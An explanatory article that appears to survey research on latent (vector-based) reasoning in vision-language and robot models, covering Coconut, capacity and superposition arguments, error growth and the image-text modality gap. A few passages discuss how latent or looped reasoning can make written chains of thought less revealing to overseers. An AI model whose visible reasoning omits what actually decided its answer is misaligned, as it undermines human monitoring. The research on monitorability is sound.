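# Can latent computation replace token generation in multimodal models? The evidence from vision, spatial reasoning and action

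## What latent computation is and what it is said to replace

Latent computation is intermediate work that a neural network passes from one step to the next as vectors (lists of real numbers), without converting it into words or other discrete symbols. Language models usually work through a hard problem by writing out their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, and taking that text back as input. The difference matters most for multimodal models, which handle images, video or robot movements as well as text, because much of what a picture contains is hard to put into words. A growing group of researchers argues that these models should use vectors for perception, memory and planning, and use language mainly to communicate with people.

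### From a photograph to a word

Suppose someone gives a vision-language model (VLM) a photograph of a kitchen counter and asks how many mugs stand behind the kettle. A VLM is a language model that also takes images, through a separate network called a vision encoder. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 processes an image of 896 by 896 pixels. The model divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, making a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The vision encoder produces a vector for each patch. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and a learned linear map then converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width the language model uses.

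Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses more vectors for the same photograph. It divides the image into 16-pixel patches and merges them in blocks of four, which yields 784 vectors by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small trained network merges the patches, and features from three different depths of the vision encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model.

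Most papers confusingly call these vectors "visual tokens". Strictly, a token is one item from a fixed, finite list, such as a word piece, an image code, or a robot movement rounded to one of a set number of bins. Some systems convert images into codes from such a list, but the 784 vectors do not come from one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the earlier Qwen2.5-VL models put patch vectors into the language model's context exactly as they would put token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. The photograph therefore enters the language model without being converted into words.

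The question about the mugs follows as ordinary tokens, each with its embedding, and the whole sequence passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for every position in the sequence. Qwen3.5-9B, a more recent model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). These vectors lie in a continuous space called the model's latent space. A mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it, so the hidden state at the end of the question can include information from the patches around the kettle.

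A discrete choice comes only at the top of the stack. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write $e(x)$ for the embedding of token $x$, $h_t$ for the last layer's hidden state at position $t$, and $W$ for the weights of the output layer. In slightly simplified form, and with patch vectors taking the place of some of the embeddings:

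$$h_t = \text{Transformer}\big(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_t)\big)_t \qquad p(x_{t+1}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then samples one token, say "Two", which reduces the thousands of numbers in $h_t$ to a single vocabulary entry. It appends that token's embedding to the sequence and runs the network again.

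Sampling a token discards less information than it may seem. Later positions can still attend to the hidden states of earlier ones, layer by layer, and the patch vectors stay in the context, so the model can use the kettle's patches again after it has written about the kettle. The loss affects results that the network reaches in its later layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the sampled text, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to take that route. For example, if the network works out near the top layer that one mug is half behind another, and later computation needs that fact from the bottom layer up, the fact has to be put into words.

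### Feeding the vector back

Hao and colleagues changed one step of this loop in December 2024. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), skips the sampling and uses the last hidden state itself as the next input. With $E_t$ for the sequence of input vectors up to position $t$, the two loops are:

$$\text{token loop:}\;\; E_{t+1} = [E_t,\; e(x_{t+1})] \qquad\qquad \text{latent loop:}\;\; E_{t+1} = [E_t,\; h_t]$$

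A vector passed on in this way is called a latent token. A special marker after the question starts the latent stretch, and a second marker ends it after a set number of vectors. The model then returns to producing text.

Training is the hard part, since nobody can say what the correct vector would be. Hao and colleagues began with worked solutions in text and removed them bit by bit. At stage $k$ they deleted the first $k$ written steps and put latent tokens in their place, one per step for logic problems and two per step for arithmetic. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises at that stage, where $x$ is the question, $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are the written steps and $h_k$ is the latent state:

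$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(s_{k+1},\dots,s_M \mid h_k, x)\big]$$

Under this formula, $h_k$ only has to make the remaining text easier to predict, so it need not encode the deleted steps. The training signal can reach $h_k$ because gradients can flow back through vectors, which they cannot do through sampled tokens. Training is slower, however, because each example with $n$ latent tokens needs $n+1$ sequential passes through the network.

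The experiments used GPT-2, a small text-only model from 2019. GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for these experiments, requires the model to find a path through linked statements about invented categories. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
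| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with a fixed "pause" token instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's vectors without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Question and answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

Coconut became well known for its result on ProsQA, where it beat written reasoning by 20 points. Most of that lead must come from the staged training and very little from the content of the vectors, because replacing the vectors with a meaningless pause token, or with nothing, worked almost as well. Hao and colleagues attribute the result to the ability of one vector to hold several candidate next steps at once. GSM8k is better evidence that the vectors carry information, because there they beat the pause token by ten points. They still scored nine points below written reasoning, though with about a third as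 many generated steps. Without written solutions to start from, the method did no better than training on answers alone.

Coconut did not use images. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) groups it with later methods such as LVR, Monet and Mull-Tokens, several of which apply the idea to VLMs. In *LanteRn* (2026), a typical example, the model alternates between writing words and emitting latent visual states. The first phase of training ties those states to the vision encoder's output, so the vectors have a target, unlike those in Coconut. For the kitchen photograph, such a model might write a phrase about the kettle, emit a few vectors carrying detail from the area behind it, and then write the number of mugs. The usual motive, as *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) puts it, is that text-only chains of thought tend to lose fine spatial detail.

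Another design still generates tokens in a loop but adds a second loop within each step. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before the output layer picks a token. The technique appears to have reached commercial systems. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a press report that OpenAI used it in its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would mean that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning.

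### What is actually in dispute

Every neural network computes in vectors. A plain VLM that answers "Two" without writing out any reasoning has done all its work in latent space. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text covers only part of its computation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the content a model can report is a small set of representations on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Designs differ in what they pass between steps, what they store for later (an agent's memory can be a file of notes or a bank of vectors), and what they output, so it is more useful to compare them on these points than to ask whether models should compute in vectors or words.

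A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output robot movements. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink", and produces commands for the arm. Those commands can be continuous numbers, or tokens if each movement is rounded to one of a fixed number of bins.

A model can also do without words in its training objective. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the representation of a missing or future piece of its input, where other models predict the pixels or the words themselves. One such model, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it picked up and placed objects in two unfamiliar laboratories with 65 to 80% success, by the figures that Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

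### The proposal for a shared workspace

*The Latent Space*, an April 2026 survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues, makes the broadest case for latent computation. Its closing outlook is that language may remain the interface for instruction, generation and verification, while latent space becomes "the internal workspace where models think, understand, simulate, remember, and act". Vision, memory, planning and movement would all use one continuous medium and would not need to exchange descriptions in text.

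A VLM writes its reasoning in discrete text tokens, but it does not convert the input image into them, as the kitchen photograph example shows. Part of the motivation for latent computation relies on a looser description of current models. Yu and colleagues write that VLMs face a bottleneck because they convert visual content into discrete text tokens. Any benefit from latent computation has to come in the steps after the model has received the image.

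The survey also takes two positions on how far the change should go. One passage says that the promise of latent space "lies not in replacing explicit textual tokens" but in coordinating different kinds of information. The next sentence suggests that latent space may become the principal medium of general-purpose models, and a later passage expects future systems to put only their final outputs and selected checkpoints into words. Such a model would replace nearly all the text that now makes up a chain of thought. The two positions are compatible only if "replacing tokens" means removing language from the system's inputs and outputs, which hardly anyone proposes. Verification is a further difficulty, because the survey relies on language for it while conceding that latent work is hard to evaluate, control and interpret. Xie and Alanwar, who argue mostly from research on human language and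 thought, also want to keep language for a model's inputs and outputs and out of its internal representation, but they say more bluntly that this reduces auditability.

### Three claims and how to test them

The proposal combines three logically independent claims: that vectors are a better medium for computation than tokens, that one vector space can serve all modalities, and that language should remain the interface.

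A fair test of the claim that vectors are a better medium for reasoning than tokens would use one base model and one set of training problems, and vary only whether the intermediate steps are tokens or vectors. Higher accuracy for the latent version would support the claim, as would equal accuracy with less computation. But accuracy should also fall when an experimenter replaces the vectors with filler or with vectors from an unrelated question. If it doesn't, the model has reached its answer without using its latent tokens, a failure known as latent bypass, and the better score is evidence for something else, such as the training schedule. Coconut's results on ProsQA have this weakness. A text-based model that matched the latent version once it had the same training data would be more direct evidence against the claim.

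The claim about one shared space needs different evidence. It depends on whether a component that learned from text, stored memories or movements can use a vector from a photograph unchanged, and whether training on one kind of input improves performance on another. A lasting modality gap, meaning a separation between a model's representations of images and of text with the same meaning, would count against the claim if it interfered with such exchanges. Better results from systems that keep separate spaces and translate between them would also count against it. Equal vector width doesn't prove that a space is shared. The first training stage of Qwen3-VL uses about 67 billion tokens to train only the merging network, with the vision encoder and the language model both frozen. A connector that needs so much training is plainly translating between two spaces, though the later stages, which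 train everything together, may bring them closer. A robot controller could also work best with continuous movement vectors that are useless to any language component, which would support vectors as a medium but wouldn't be evidence for a common space.

The claim that language serves as the interface needs separate tests for instruction and checking. To test instruction, an experimenter can hold a scene fixed, change the words and see whether the behaviour changes. Xie and Alanwar did this with a robot policy in simulation. It carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, but in none where the layout of the scene already pointed to a different one, so a model that accepts instructions in English evidently may not follow them. To test checking, an experimenter can plant a clue that decides the answer and see whether the model mentions it in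 its text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, in such a test, extra loops made the written reasoning less revealing on some tasks, although looped models were not substantially worse than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The claim would fail if a latent system's text for its overseers regularly left out what had decided the answer, however fluent the text was.

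## Theoretical arguments about what words and vectors can carry

The best-known theoretical argument for vectors counts bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most $\log_2 150{,}000$ bits, or about 17.2. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has a nominal ceiling of 65,536 bits, so one vector could in theory hold as much as a long essay:

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 16}{\log_2 150{,}000} \approx \frac{65{,}536}{17.2} \approx 3{,}800 \text{ tokens}$$

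*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) repeats the calculation for a narrower model and finds a "bandwidth gap" of about 2,700 to one. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much of a vector's capacity a model can use.

### How much of the ceiling is usable

The calculation treats every pattern of bits as a separate message. A network can't use most of them, because two vectors that differ only in the last bit of one number produce nearly the same output. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the 16 bits per dimension with $B_{\text{eff}}$, the number of bits that survive noise. In its comparison, $N$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ carry at most $N\log_2|V|$ bits, and $n$ vectors of width $d$ carry at most $n\,d\,B_{\text{eff}}$.

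*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) gives a rough value for $B_{\text{eff}}$. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues froze a language model, put one trainable vector in front of its input, and adjusted that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors also have 4,096 numbers, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy. The model could have guessed part of each passage without the vector. The vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty, which is 1.2 bits per number and about 7% of the nominal ceiling. With random words, the longest passage was only half as long, but the vector still supplied about 4,500 bits.

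Even 4,900 bits is probably too high an estimate for latent reasoning. Kuratov and colleagues searched for the best vector for each text, whereas a network produces a latent token in a single pass. They report that systems that compute a compressed vector directly rarely fit more than ten tokens into each vector without loss. A reasoning model also has to compute with the vector's contents, which is harder than reproducing them.

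Text can carry the same 4,900 bits by using more tokens. If every token were equally likely, it would take about 280. Ordinary prose is predictable and carried only about three bits per token in these tests, so it would need nearer 1,600. That takes a lot of computation, but reasoning models routinely write chains of that length. The capacity argument therefore supports the claim that a vector carries more bits per step than a token, but it doesn't identify anything vectors can express that text can't.

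### What the data processing inequality proves

A second argument holds that putting an image into words must lose information. Its mathematical basis is the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be a scene, $Y$ the patch vectors that a vision encoder computes from a photograph of it, and $Z$ a caption written from $Y$ alone. Then

$$X \to Y \to Z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. No caption can contain more about the scene than the patch vectors did, and a short one will usually contain much less.

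The inequality holds for any $Z$. Latent tokens computed from the patches can't add information either, so the theorem doesn't show that vectors have an advantage over words. It also doesn't determine how much information is lost. Captions lose detail because they are short. Text could record a photograph exactly as a list of pixel values, but an uncompressed colour image of 896 by 896 pixels comes to about 19 million bits, or at least 1.1 million tokens.

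Whether the lost detail matters depends on the question. If $A$ is the correct answer, a caption is good enough whenever $I(A;Z) = I(A;Y)$. For example, "Two mugs stand behind the kettle" is enough to count the mugs, although it omits the colour of the wall. A caption is most likely to omit a detail the question requires when the system writes it before knowing the question.

An ordinary VLM doesn't meet the theorem's premise, because the patch vectors stay in its context and the answer can depend on both $Y$ and $Z$. The inequality matters when text replaces the image, for example when an agent keeps written notes and discards the video, or when a captioning model passes its output to a text-only planner.

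The inequality also limits what capacity can explain about reasoning. Coconut's latent tokens are a fixed function of the question, so they add no information to it. They can only help by putting intermediate results into a form that the next pass can use. That benefit comes from computation, and the more interesting theory is about the number of steps rather than the number of bits.

### Searching a graph with one vector

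Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove the main positive result in *Reasoning by Superposition*. The model receives a directed graph (a list of one-way links between points), a starting point and two candidate destinations. Exactly one of the destinations can be reached from the starting point by following the links, and the model has to name it. The task is an abstract version of ProsQA, the puzzle on which Coconut did so well.

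In their construction each vertex $v$ has an embedding $u_v$, and all the embeddings are perpendicular to each other and of length one. If $V_c$ is the set of vertices within $c$ links of the start, the latent token after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

A single vector thus holds every node the search has reached, which Zhu and colleagues call a superposition. This superposition grows as the search proceeds, for example in a graph with the links r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, d→g and f→h, where the task is to decide whether g or h can be reached from r.

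| Step | Vertices in the vector | Latent token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | $u_r$ |
| 1 | r, a, b | $(u_r+u_a+u_b)/\sqrt3$ |
| 2 | r, a, b, c, d | $(u_r+u_a+u_b+u_c+u_d)/\sqrt5$ |
| 3 | r, a, b, c, d, g | $(u_r+u_a+u_b+u_c+u_d+u_g)/\sqrt6$ |

Two transformer layers are enough for each step. The first copies the source and target of every link onto a marker token for that link. The second uses attention to compare the current vector with each source. At step 1 the inner product is $1/\sqrt3$ for links that start at r, a or b, and zero for those that start at d or f. Attention therefore adds the targets a, b, c and d to the vector, along with small amounts of g and h, because it never gives anything exactly zero weight. A feed-forward layer removes vertices that fall below a threshold and gives the rest equal weight. After step 3 the vector's inner product is $1/\sqrt6$ (about 0.41) with $u_g$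 and zero with $u_h$, so the model answers g.

A written chain that names one vertex at a time also needs three steps if it goes b, d, g. If it tries a first, it reaches the dead end at c, starts again from b, and names five vertices in total. The gap widens as the graph grows. The theorem uses $D$ latent steps, where $D$ is the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between connected vertices). Zhu and colleagues compare this with order $n^2$ written steps for $n$ vertices, the best result they knew for a transformer of fixed depth, and leave open whether fewer written steps would be enough.

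Fewer written steps are often enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a written search whose length is of order $|E|\log|V|$, for $|E|$ links and $|V|$ vertices, and transformers trained on it solved graphs of 5 to 35 vertices perfectly. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove that, in an abstract model that caps how much information a transformer can gather per token, the written chain must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. They also found that the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly linearly on such problems. For a graph with 100 vertices, 200 links and a diameter of 8, that means 8 latent steps against between 200 and 1,300 written ones, ignoring constant factors. The latent method still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than 8 steps against 10,000.

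Fewer steps do not necessarily mean less total computation, however. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reduces the number of steps further, to a logarithmic number of loops, by joining known routes end to end so that their length doubles each time. But it warns that total computation does not fall correspondingly. Zhu and colleagues' construction requires wide vectors because it needs one perpendicular direction per vocabulary item, and 150,000 such directions don't fit into 4,096 dimensions. Nearly perpendicular directions would fit, but with some interference.

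A plain sum also loses the order of the tokens, which is harmless in a search but not in arithmetic. In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) work out when a weighted sum preserves order. With equal weights, "3 + 3" and "3 3 +" give the same vector. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for the three positions, the token "3" totals 5/7 in the first and 6/7 in the second. The sequence can be recovered exactly if and only if no two sets of positions have the same total weight. Precision quickly becomes a problem because a span of 20 tokens has over a million sets of positions, while a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values.

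Small trained models can search this way. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on a version of ProsQA, and it scored nearly 100% with latent tokens and about 75% with written steps. Its vectors lay closest to the vertices at the edge of the search. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, confirmed that such a model relies on its vectors, since accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. But when they fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 in the same way, it scored 99.0% with or without latent tokens, and the final answer dominated the vectors from the first step. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same search-like pattern in a control model that passed no vectors between steps. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that pretrained models search this way, though it is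 good evidence that the architecture permits it.

### Where written steps do better

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the comparison to calculations in general. The expression (1+2)×(3+4) has three operations but a depth of two, because the additions can happen at the same time. Xu and Sato prove that a written chain can evaluate a calculation in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations, and a latent chain in a number proportional to the depth, provided the vectors are wide enough. In their tests, a looped transformer decided whether points in a 32-vertex graph were connected with 99% accuracy after six loops. A written chain reached 88% accuracy after 32 steps and needed 64 to reach 100%. Each loop requires more computation than a written step because it reprocesses the whole sequence, although Xu and Sato argue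 that the delay for the user is comparable.

The result reverses for approximate counting, such as estimating how many settings of a hundred switches satisfy some rule. There are too many settings to check them all, but for many such rules, carefully designed random sampling gives a reliable estimate. A written chain can do this because the software samples each token, so every step can include a random choice. In Xu and Sato's definition, latent steps are deterministic. If some counting problems have efficient random methods but no efficient deterministic ones, which is plausible but unproved, written chains can solve problems that latent chains of any polynomial length cannot. The same holds for drawing fair samples. When the task was to colour graphs at random, their looped model kept producing colourings from a small subset of the valid ones.

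The weakness comes from the latent chain being deterministic, not from its use of vectors. The theorem would not apply to a chain with random noise added at each step, though adding noise has its own drawback.

### Rounding as error correction

When a model picks a token, it rounds. Slight errors in the hidden state disappear as long as the same token still has the highest score, and the next step starts from that token's exact embedding. A latent chain passes the errors on. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* gives a formula for the expected squared error after $M$ steps, if each step adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ dimensions and multiplies existing errors by $L$:

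$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_M\|^2 = \frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

How fast the error grows depends on $L$. When $L$ is 1.1, the error is about ten times that of a single step after six steps and 66,000 times after fifty. When $L$ is 0.9, it levels off at about five times. The paper defines $L$ as the most that a step can stretch an error, so the formula gives an upper limit. Long latent chains are therefore not bound to fail, but they need training that keeps $L$ below one.

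Tokens also give only limited protection against noise. The accompanying theorem, that written chains are immune to small noise, covers only noise too small to change any token, so it is true almost by definition. Larger noise produces a wrong token, which then stays in the text. Some noise also bypasses the rounding to tokens, because later positions can attend directly to earlier hidden states.

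The paper also claims a trade-off between exploration and exact execution. If the top token has probability $p$, its score leads the runner-up's by at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This minimum lead is 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99 but only 0.4 when $p$ is 0.6. A higher $p$ therefore makes the model's choice of token more resistant to noise, but leaves less probability for exploring alternatives. The trade-off applies to a single chain, and the paper concedes that sampling several written chains restores exploration.

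Noise tests on GPT-2 gave the predicted pattern. On GSM8k, written reasoning held steady up to a threshold and then collapsed, whereas latent reasoning got worse with even the smallest disturbance. On ProsQA, noise barely affected the latent model, and the paper concludes that exploratory tasks tolerate imprecise states. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' result suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the model may not have been using the vectors, so noise in them did little harm. The evidence for the arithmetic half of the trade-off is stronger. When Aswal and colleagues removed Coconut's latent tokens on GSM8k, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the vectors did carry part of the calculation there.

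The error-correction argument is a good one for discrete steps but a weak one for natural language, because the tokens don't have to be words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) converts latent states into items from a discrete list that has no direct meaning in English, partly to stop errors from building up. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) also uses discrete internal states, and randomly corrupts some of them during training so that the model learns to detect and correct errors. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) turns each predicted vector into a sentence and back, which limits the build-up of errors but takes more computation.

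### Reinforcement learning without token probabilities

Many of the recent gains in written reasoning come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. As *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) sets out, the standard methods rely on a ratio between the probability of each token $y_t$ under the current model and under a reference version:

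$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Coconut's vectors have no such probability. The same question always produces the same latent chain, so there are no varied attempts to compare and no probabilities to put into the ratio. One remedy is to add random noise to the token scores and feed back a weighted mixture of token embeddings, whose probability density has a known formula. *SLPO* (2026) points out that such remedies depend on token distributions or special output layers, and don't work for models that feed back their hidden states directly.

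Averaging causes problems even with probabilities. If one good route passes a table on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes through the table. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) identifies this problem in latent chains, where rewarding several correct paths at once can push the model towards a vector that belongs to none of them. It instead learns from one selected correct path. It is also hard to tell which latent token contributed to a right answer. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) estimates each latent thought's contribution by generating several answers from it and averaging their rewards.

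Rewarding only the final answer gives a weak training signal. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2's latent tokens on answers alone, nearly all of the signal went to the first token, and the model did no better than one without intermediate steps. These obstacles come from the training method, and researchers may well overcome them. Robot controllers have long learned continuous movements through reinforcement learning, because their networks can output a probability distribution over movements.

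### Carrying the results over to images and actions

The capacity calculation and the data processing inequality apply to any kind of data, but the step-count theorems are about symbolic problems, and nearly all the experiments above used small models and text or symbols. A photograph doesn't come with a list of vertices and perpendicular embeddings, so the superposition theorem can't be applied to it directly. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) found that in visual reasoning, latent tokens kept high entropy until just before the answer, meaning that probability stayed spread over many options. The model may be holding several hypotheses open, as in superposition, but the entropy could also be high because the vectors contain nothing decisive.

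The error-correction argument applies better to some multimodal tasks than to others. It fits counting mugs, which needs an exact result, much like arithmetic. A robot arm, however, gets a new camera image after each movement and can correct its course. The compounding formula leaves out this correction, and rounding the arm's movements to a fixed list adds another error. The formula fits better when a robot plans a long sequence of movements in advance without taking new images.

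None of these results bears on whether one space can serve all modalities. The main theoretical argument that it can is the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a common representation of the world. This hypothesis rests on different assumptions from the results above.

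## Measurements of how far image and text representations lie apart

If models trained on images and on text converged on one representation of the world, a photograph and its caption would end up with nearly the same vector. They don't, even in models built for that purpose. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Its training on captioned photographs pulls each photograph's vector towards its caption's. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, nevertheless found CLIP's image vectors and text vectors in two separate regions. They called this separation the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the two centres, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of the $i$-th image and its caption, all of length one:

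$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i \right\|$$

For CLIP the distance was 0.82, and the largest possible value is 2.

### What the distance does and doesn't affect

A gap need not stop a model from matching images to words, as an example with three-dimensional vectors shows.

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a mug | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Photograph of a kettle | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
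| The word "mug" | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| The word "kettle" | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The centres are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.4, 0.4), so the gap is 1.2. Each photograph still matches the right word. For example, the mug photograph has an inner product of 0.28 with "mug" and −0.36 with "kettle". But if the mug photograph is used to search images and words together, the kettle photograph ranks above the word "mug", because its inner product with the mug photograph is 0.36.

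Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found the same pattern in CLIP and in SigLIP, a similar model from Google. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the centres of the image and text vectors, much like the first coordinate in the example. When images and captions shared one search index, deleting that direction raised a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 from 0.0002 to 0.216. But the same deletion lowered recall by seven points in ordinary searches from images to captions or from captions to images. Subtracting each modality's whole centre worked better, improving image classification by 2.5 points and lowering recall by 1.4 points, though image and text vectors still had different distributions in 21 of the 23 cases.

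The distance also doesn't reliably indicate a model's quality. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the distance mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but accuracy at classifying images without task-specific training didn't improve steadily as it shrank. A fixed offset should matter even less inside a VLM, because the connector between the vision encoder and the language model can learn to subtract it.

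### Why the gap arises

Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the encoders' random initial weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs to vectors within a narrow cone. With random weights, the outputs of one standard image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Two encoders with different random weights have different cones, so a gap exists before training, even if both encoders process the same images.

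Training doesn't close it. To match $N$ photographs to $N$ captions, CLIP minimises the following loss, plus a mirror-image term for matching captions to photographs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in score affect the loss, and it reached 0.01 during CLIP's training. In the example, the first coordinate adds −0.36 to every score between a photograph and a word, so it cancels out of the fraction. Deleting that coordinate and rescaling the vectors would widen the right word's lead from 0.64 to 1. At a temperature of 1, this would lower the loss from 0.42 to 0.31. At 0.01, the loss is practically zero either way, so training does not move the two groups together.

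With real data, the contrastive loss used to train CLIP can push image and text vectors apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted these vectors towards each other, the loss rose at the model's own temperature. Based on a simulation, they suggest that the cause is pairs that are mislabelled or hard to tell apart. When they started a training run with the gap almost closed, at 0.04, it widened to 0.75, compared with 1.30 after an ordinary start.

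Later papers disagree about the causes. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) found that raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.05 during training narrowed the gap and improved retrieval, which supports the role of temperature. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives a theorem in which neither temperature nor the width of the cones affects whether the gap eventually closes. It attributes the gap to dimension collapse, in which the vectors use only some of the available directions, and suggests that this happens because images contain more information than their captions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) instead attributes the gap to the loss, which contrasts each item only with items of the other modality, and proposes adding contrasts within each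 modality. Better training can remove a gap caused by the loss but can't add information missing from the captions, so the cause matters for the idea of a shared space.

### Structure and lost information

Distance between image and text representations is easy to confuse with differences in structure and with lost information. An image model might place mugs near kettles because they appear in the same kitchens, while a text model places mugs near cups. No shift or rotation would then make the two spaces match, even if their centres coincided. Aligning the spaces also can't restore details that a caption left out.

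Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, compared the cosine similarity of two photographs with that of their captions. The two values would be equal if a rotation could turn the image space into the text space. Two pictures of small birds on branches had a cosine similarity of −0.06, but their captions had one of 0.97. The values differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs in COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. Compared with the typical difference between two text models, the difference was 1.3 times as large between two image models and 3.3 times as large between an image model and a text model.

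However, this measure reflects more than the difference between images and text. DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder both process images, but the same calculation gave a factor of 10.9 between them. CLIP's narrow cones may explain this, because they raise all its cosines.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", using 746 concepts represented by words or by averaged photographs. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every image model. They conclude that no linear map can connect image and text representations, because such a map would have to preserve every exact linear relation between concepts. This conclusion is too strong because the analogies are only approximate. In a space of 768 dimensions, a common width for image encoders, a linear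 map could fit all 746 concepts exactly and still fail on a new one. In practice, a map is useful only if it works for concepts it wasn't trained on.

### Does misalignment cause failures?

Gideoni and colleagues tested this by removing all captioned images of a few concepts, such as pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from a VLM's training data. The vision encoder had learned to classify these objects from images alone and the language model knew the words, so only the connection between the two was missing.

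| Model | Concepts left out | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Image captioning, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages show how often the model's description named the concept. With the full data, the same components named it 87.3% of the time, so the image vectors contained the necessary information. The failure therefore came from structure, because what the connector learned about other objects seldom carried over to a new one, though 21.5% is well above zero. The test probably exaggerates the problem for current models. LLaVA normally uses CLIP's image encoder, which has already learned from captions, but Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with one that had never seen text.

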